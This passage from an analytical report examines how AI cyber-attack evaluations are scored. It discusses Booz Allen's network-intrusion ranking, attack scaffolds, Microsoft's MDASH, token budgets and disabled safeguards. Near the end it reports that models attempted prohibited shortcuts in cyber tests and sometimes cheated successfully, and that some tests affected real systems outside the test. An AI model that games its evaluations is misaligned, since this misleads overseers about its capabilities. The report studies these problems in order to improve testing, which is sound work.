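| 4 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 | Full control |
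| 5 | Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 | Moving between machines |
| 6 | GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | 37 | Full control |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | 36 | Obtaining login details |
| 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 | Getting into the network |

The ranking lists the top model only as "Claude Mythos", but Booz Allen elsewhere calls it "Claude Mythos-5", so the tested version was apparently Claude Mythos 5, not the earlier Mythos Preview.

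Four models reached full control at least once, but only Mythos did so without a login. With the stolen login, Mythos succeeded in every attempt. Sanabria reads Booz Allen's charts as showing that the other three reached full control only occasionally.

Booz Allen repeated each test but doesn't say how many times, so "every attempt" is hard to interpret. Three successes in three attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 29%, by the method used for the cyber ranges' confidence intervals. For ten out of ten, the lower limit would be 69%.

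Mythos 5 later completed AISI's Doing Life range in only two of ten attempts. The tests differed in starting conditions and setup, but the contrast suggests that Booz Allen's network was easier to take over, at least for an attacker with a login.

Booz Allen also reports that only Anthropic's leading models identified the real vulnerability, and that only Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. Another leading model analysed the right part of the code but classified it as safe.

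Booz Allen writes that American, Chinese, open and closed models all scored near the maximum on the planted vulnerability, yet eight of the 18 models have a vulnerability score of zero. Perhaps the statement covers only some of the models, or some models refused the task.

Averaging the two scores also affects the order. By intrusion score alone, Muse Spark 1.1 would be second and Kimi K3 would fall from fifth to eighth. GLM-5.2 did better than Kimi K3 at intrusion in Booz Allen's test, but Kimi K3 got further on The Last Ones in the British and American test. A model's rank therefore depends partly on the network and how testers run the model, even when all models in a test have the same conditions.

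In Booz Allen's table, the American models average 38 and the Chinese models 19, which suggests a difference even though Booz Allen saw "no substantial differentiation" between them. Without Mythos, the American average is still 33. Some of the Chinese models are small, however, so these averages reflect which models were selected more than how capable each country's best models are. Among the leading models, China's Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 scored close to every American model except the top three.

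### Changes by late October

The September ranking soon changed. On 9 September Booz Allen added GPT-6 Astra, which by Sanabria's reading became the second model with full marks for the intrusion. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), updated on 28 October, covers 30 models and ranks Claude Opus 5 first. Opus 5 took full control of the network in every attempt, with and without a login.

Opus 5 reached the final stage in every attempt, but its intrusion score cannot have been above 86, which was still the highest American score in October. The score must therefore depend on something besides reaching full control, so Mythos's 86 does not mean that it failed in 14% of its attempts.

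The best intrusion score for a Chinese model rose from 47 to 70 with GLM-5.3-Flash, which ranked seventh overall and which people can run on their own computers. In September, Booz Allen predicted that most models would be able to complete the whole attack within six months, and by late October it counted three that could.

Scores in the October index reflect refusals as well as ability. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks, and Booz Allen did not have the special access that might have prevented these refusals.

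### Claude Sonnet with a scaffold

Booz Allen describes its follow-up in a single sentence: "when paired with an attack harness, Claude Sonnet rivaled Claude Mythos' performance." The company does not give Sonnet's version or score, the number of attempts, or the part of the test on which Sonnet rivalled Mythos.

The model was very probably Sonnet 5, the only Sonnet in the ranking. In *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Constantin (2026) identifies it as the model in 15th place and describes the scaffold as closing a 67-point gap, the difference between the two models' unaided scores of 80 and 13. Booz Allen published no score for Sonnet with the scaffold, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gap the scaffold closed. "Rivaled" could mean that Sonnet came close without matching Mythos.

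The comparison probably concerns the intrusion. Booz Allen discusses scaffolds mainly as a way to keep a model on track through a long attack, and says that fairly simple software helped less capable models get from a near miss to full control. If Sonnet 5 equalled Mythos's intrusion score but still scored zero on vulnerabilities, its index would be

(0 + 86) / 2 = 43.

That would be a large improvement, putting it fourth in the September ranking, but it would still be 37 points behind Mythos.

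It also matters whether Sonnet had the stolen login. Three other models had already taken control of the network at least once without a scaffold, apparently with that login. Only Mythos had succeeded without the login in the September ranking, so repeating that would be much more impressive.

Part of the improvement may have come from fewer refusals. Booz Allen found that a model may refuse an attack in one setup and carry it out in another with different tools or wording. Sonnet 5 scored lower on the intrusion than several open-weight models, which is surprising for a recent Anthropic model. If it refused some of the attack when it worked alone, its score of 13 understates its skill, and the scaffold improved that skill less than it appears.

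A large effect is still plausible, since the choice of scaffold also made a big difference in Semgrep's tests. Booz Allen's models started with even less support, which left more room for improvement. Unlike Semgrep, however, Booz Allen did not publish its counts.

Booz Allen has a direct commercial interest in these findings. In the press release for the report, Booz Allen (2026) also introduced Vellox Labs Guile, a product meant to disrupt attacks by AI systems. The company says its methods reduced such attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. In the report, it urges the US government to speed up work on both AI-enabled attack and defence, which is business it could hope to win. The claim that even modest models are dangerous with the right software makes the threat look wider and the product more useful, so the missing numbers matter more.

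### Mythos with the same help

A fair test of the scaffold would run both models with and without it. Booz Allen has published only two of the four scores:

| Model | Without a scaffold | With a scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 80 | Not published |
| Claude Sonnet, probably Sonnet 5 | 13 | "Rivaled" Mythos, no score published |

The missing score for Mythos matters because the scaffold might help it too. Comparing a weaker model with the scaffold to a stronger one without it doesn't show which would score higher under the same conditions. An attacker with access to both models would presumably use the scaffold with the stronger one.

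Even if Sonnet caught up under equal conditions, the network might simply be too easy to separate the two. Suppose that one model succeeds in 10% of its attempts and another in 90%, and that a scaffold multiplies each model's odds of success by ten. The success rates become

- weaker model: odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 9, or about 53%
- stronger model: odds of 9 to 1 become 90 to 1, or about 99%.

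The gap shrinks from 80 percentage points to 46, even though the scaffold multiplied both models' odds of success by the same factor. On a harder network, the stronger model's advantage might return. Mythos succeeded in every attempt with the stolen login, so a scaffold could not improve its success rate there. A scaffold might have made Mythos faster or cheaper, or more reliable without the login, but Booz Allen published no such comparison.

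Unaided scores are still useful because they show which models need the least help and aren't inflated for models that happen to suit a particular scaffold. The need for help can also disappear as models improve. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 needed a special toolkit to succeed in simulated network attacks, while Sonnet 4.5 could do similar work without it on some networks.

But an unaided score is a poor guide to the most an attacker could achieve, because attackers can use supporting software. A low score may mean that the model lacks a necessary skill, or only that it loses track of a long task. Supporting software is much more likely to fix the second problem.

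The biggest gap in the evidence concerns open-weight models. Booz Allen acknowledges that it does not know how far they, or Chinese models generally, could get with a well-designed scaffold. It still says its results "strongly suggest" that combinations capable of the whole attack already exist, but for open-weight models it is extrapolating from a closed Claude model. The October index doesn't fill this gap, because it still tests every model without a scaffold.

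### Microsoft's MDASH

Microsoft has published more detailed evidence on how much supporting software can add, although it covers finding vulnerabilities rather than crossing a network. Its MDASH system combines several AI models and more than 100 specialised agents, and checks its findings before reporting them. *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that MDASH, using generally available models, scored 88.45% on CyberGym in May 2026. The next entry on the public leaderboard had 83.1%.

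This lead is consistent with Microsoft's view that the system matters more than any one model, but doesn't prove it, because the comparison is with another leaderboard entry and not with MDASH's own models working alone. MDASH also uses frontier models for the hardest reasoning, so its score doesn't show that a good system can make up for weak models.

A later experiment comes closer to isolating the system's effect. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt MDASH, kept the same models and raised the score to 96.5%. Failures on the 1,507 tasks fell from about 174 to 52, or by 70%.

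The true gain may be smaller. The June score counts any crash, even one caused by a vulnerability other than the one in the task. If the May score used a stricter count, some of the improvement came from the change in scoring. Microsoft also used CyberGym results to decide what to change, so the new version may work better on this benchmark than on unfamiliar software.

Microsoft then tried newer models on the 52 remaining failures. Different combinations solved 19 to 23 of them, which would raise the overall score to about 98% if the newer models also solved every task the old ones had solved. The newer models added only one or two percentage points, compared with eight for the rebuild, but they had far fewer failures left to fix. They solved 37–44% of those failures, while the rebuild solved 70% of the failures it started with. Some of the newer models' successes may also have come from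 having another try, since Microsoft doesn't report rerunning the old models on the same 52 tasks.

Tests on Microsoft's own software reduce the worry about training data. MDASH found all 21 vulnerabilities that the company had planted in an unpublished program, with no false positives in that run. It also helped researchers find 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows, which Microsoft announced in May before listing ten more in June. These discoveries show that the system is useful outside a benchmark, but they don't show how many of the vulnerabilities a single model would have found with the same time and budget.

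Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since it was testing MDASH with customers in a private preview. But unlike Booz Allen, it published scores from before and after the change and an account of the 52 remaining failures. In 34 of them, MDASH could not produce a working demonstration of the vulnerability. In ten others, it found the right vulnerability but wrongly discarded it as a false positive.

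## What can change a score besides the model's ability

Besides supporting software, other test conditions can raise or lower a model's score, such as how long it may work and whether its safeguards are on. Testers don't all set these conditions the same way.

### Token budgets

The limit on a single attempt varies widely, even within one institute:

| Test | Limit on each attempt | Attempts per task |
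|---|---|---|
| AISI's narrow tasks, for trends over time | 2.5 million tokens | 5 |
| AISI's narrow tasks, larger budget | 50 million tokens | 5 |
| The Last Ones | 100 million tokens | Usually 10 |
| ExploitBench | 300 turns | 3, or 5 in OpenAI's tests |

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how AISI and Irregular tested the effect of limits on tokens and turns. Each ran models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private task collection. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Larger budgets raised success rates for both older and newer models, but more for the newer ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

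AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5.4 points. Both groups had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and they couldn't fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

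A single run with the larger budget was affordable, costing AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, running all 96 tasks five times each would cost about $4,800 per model.

A larger budget can still be an expensive way to succeed. Irregular proposes a measure that makes this visible:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes.

In AISI's example, the model succeeds in 5% of attempts with a budget of 2 million tokens, so it uses about 40 million tokens per success. With a budget of 50 million it succeeds in 30% of attempts and uses somewhat less than 167 million tokens per success, because successful attempts stop early. An attacker who would accept any victim might therefore prefer many short attempts. But an attacker with one particular target may not have that option, since no number of 2-million-token attempts will complete a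 task that takes 30 million tokens.

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues extended this work to as many as 12 models and seven benchmarks, two of them in cybersecurity. On AISI's narrow tasks, all ten models they examined were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. They measured this over the last doubling of the budget:

growth at the limit = (score at 50 million − score at 25 million) / log₁₀ 2.

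A model counted as still improving if its score rose at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. This threshold is low, since with 71 tasks and five attempts at each, a model meets it if just two of its 355 attempts succeed after the 25-million-token mark. So these models had not reached their limit at 50 million tokens, but the finding doesn't show how much higher their scores would go.

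Extra tokens help much less on some other benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark whose usual token budget was already large, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens raised the score by only 0.3 percentage points. AISI thinks more compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit.

### How a fixed budget hides progress

Longer tasks generally need more tokens. AISI compared the time t that a person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it, across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The relationship was roughly

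tokens needed ∝ t^k, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0.

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These figures rise faster than that ratio implies, so they are a rough guide at best. Individual models can also use far fewer tokens. Mythos Preview, for example, solved AISI's longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens.

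A fixed budget tends to run out on the longest tasks first, and newer models have improved most on those tasks. Suppose an old model can handle one-hour tasks and a new one can handle eight-hour tasks, but the budget runs out on anything longer than two hours. The test would show a twofold improvement when the real one was eightfold.

In AISI's estimates, one recent model's 80% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. The budget also affects the apparent speed of progress. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget and 40 to 50 days at the larger one. Both ranges are much shorter than AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months, probably because they include models released since then. Over six months,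 a doubling time of 80 days means almost fivefold growth, while 45 days means about 17-fold growth.

AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token cap for its trend over time. This keeps old and new models comparable, but the trend measures only what models can do with a modest amount of computing, less than a determined attacker could afford.

If testers record how many tokens a model had used when it succeeded, one long run also gives the result for every smaller budget, assuming the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit. Testers can then compare models at a small budget and still measure what a larger one adds. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of success rate against token budget and comparing generations of models at equal budgets. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and is looking for ways to predict results at large budgets from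 runs at smaller ones.

### Elicitation and checkpoints

The scaffold affects how much a model gains from a larger token budget. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the scaffold has to condense earlier work. AISI used a compaction tool for this in its study with Irregular. Without one, a model might lose track of its progress long before it ran out of tokens, and the extra budget would seem useless.

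Elicitation can matter about as much as the budget. AISI raised one model's score by nearly 10 percentage points with two weeks of scaffold improvements. Two doublings of the budget would add about as much in AISI's 5%-to-30% example. Booz Allen's claim about Claude Sonnet suggests the effect can be even larger, although the company published no score.

Scores also depend on whether and how a model can retry a task. In the non-cyber part of their study, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit more than one answer raised scores by 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. On a set of command-line tasks, which are more like hacking than medical or exam questions are, splitting 10 million tokens across ten separate attempts raised the success rate from 66% to 72%. They did not run this comparison on the cyber tasks.

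Giving every model the same simple scaffold removes one source of unfairness, but the scaffold may still suit some models better than others. It also differs from what customers use. Someone who runs a model in its developer's own scaffold, such as OpenAI's Codex, may get better performance than AISI measured, unless the model refuses the task.

The tested version of a model may also differ from the one people end up using, as with AISI's two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined several cyber benchmarks into one index, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The early checkpoint scored close to GPT-5.5, so a tester who had only that checkpoint would have missed most of Mythos Preview's lead.

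Developers may still be training a model when it is tested before release, so an early score can be accurate for the version tested but too low for the one customers get. Testers could reduce the confusion by stating whether their checkpoint matches the released model and, if it doesn't, repeating at least some tasks on the released model.

### Disabled safeguards and the public model

A score understates what the public can do with a model if elicitation was weak, and overstates it if safeguards were disabled. AISI, in its Zero Energy report, and OpenAI (2026) warn that results with lowered safeguards don't reflect how the released model behaves. This distinction is correct, although it also benefits OpenAI.

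The released model also behaves differently for different customers. OpenAI says Astra refuses a wider range of risky cyber requests from accounts that the company considers higher-risk. In August 2026, OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across frontier models. The same capability score therefore applies to groups of users who would get very different amounts of help from the model.

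Testing with safeguards off is the right way to judge what would happen if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model's weights, which governments need to know in advance.

When a model is tested with its safeguards on, refusals lower its score, as they did in Booz Allen's October index. A developer could change such a score by adjusting a filter, without changing the model's ability.

According to Digital Watch, AISI has tested safeguards separately from capability, for example with GPT-5.5. The two results are hard to combine, but running the same cyber range with safeguards on and off would measure how much the safeguards reduce a model's success.

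### When a run goes wrong

Mistakes in a test can raise or lower a score. The setup error on Zero Energy helped the models, while a configuration mistake in another AISI cyber test made the task impossible to solve, so failing it revealed nothing about the model's ability. AISI has since said it is adding checks that tasks are solvable by the intended route, but these can't work for a range like Zero Energy, which has no intended route.

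According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model the institute examined sometimes attempted prohibited shortcuts in its cyber tests. A successful shortcut would inflate the score if it went unnoticed. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating contributed to the results.

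The assurance that a transcript review gives depends on what the reviewers can see. AISI, for example, did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. CAISI used an AI tool to search its own past transcripts and found several cases in which models had successfully cheated on coding and cyber benchmarks. The tool became more reliable when CAISI gave it the intended solutions. Testers who rely only on an automatic score could easily miss such cases, so their results deserve less confidence than results checked against the transcripts.

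AISI's *Incident Report* and later disclosures show that some 2026 evaluations also affected real systems outside the test. In response, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluation work, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

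The new controls could affect scores as well as safety, since limited internet access handicaps a model, as it did on Zero Energy. AISI would need to retest some older models under the new conditions to measure the effect. Until it does, a small difference in score between a model tested in spring and one tested in autumn is hard to interpret, even on the same range.

### Who can repeat a test

Outside testers need a developer's permission to test a closed model with its safeguards off. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It has good safety reasons to do so, but decisions about scope and access also give the company some control over how thoroughly others can test its product.

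A tester who depends on this access has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer, even if the developer isn't paying them. AISI has still published findings that developers probably didn't want published, including its account of how their models behaved during tests. Selective access may be a bigger problem than pressure over a report's wording. A developer can decide which model to submit and when, and outsiders may never learn that a test didn't take place. Irregular said OpenAI's cooperation made its in-depth work on Astra possible, and a less cooperative company would have received a shallower evaluation.

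Whether someone else can check a result depends on access to both the model and the tasks:

| | Open-weight model | Closed model with safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| Public tasks | Anyone with enough computing power | Testers whom the developer admits |
| Private tasks | The tasks' owner and its partners | The same group, if the developer also agrees |

ExploitBench results for GLM-5.2 belong in the top left of the table and Zero Energy results for Astra in the bottom right, so the strongest claims about frontier models tend to be the hardest to check.

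Second testers have rarely rerun a cyber evaluation with the same model, tasks and conditions. The closest substitute is often agreement between different tests, such as AISI's and CAISI's separate findings that GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6. Such agreement is valuable, but either test could still contain a scoring error too small to change its overall finding.

A second tester can also correct a developer's account, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's results for V4-Pro. CAISI could run its own evaluation because the weights were public, whereas it would have had to ask the developer for access to a closed model.

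### The case for private tasks

Evaluators have good reasons to keep tasks private. A published solution may end up in a model's training data, which is one explanation for Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. A model with internet access may also find the solution during the test. Publishing the task itself can be dangerous, since a detailed description of a realistic attack might help a criminal, and attackers can use a zero-day until the software's maintainers fix it and users install the patch.

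Keeping test tasks private reduces the risk of contamination but doesn't remove it. When a tester uses a closed model through its developer's service, the task passes through the developer's systems. A contract can forbid the developer from training on the task, but outsiders can't easily verify that the developer complies.

When a benchmark is private, readers can't tell whether a task labelled as expert-level is really that hard, or whether its scoring program accepts a wrong answer. Other people can find such mistakes in a public benchmark. For example, Chase Brower tested the repaired FreeBSD code and found a false-positive problem that AISLE's original experiment had missed.

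Evaluators can share some information without releasing everything. CAISI suggests that evaluation developers could provide solutions only on request, which would let another tester review transcripts properly. A government institute could also let a trusted counterpart run its private tasks, preferably with a separate setup so that both institutes don't repeat the same mistakes.

Evaluators have much less reason to withhold the test conditions. AISI has called for them to report token counts, turn limits, cost caps and time limits, and notes that not all evaluators do so consistently. Those figures would help readers distinguish a weak model from one that ran out of budget, without showing attackers how to solve any of the tasks.
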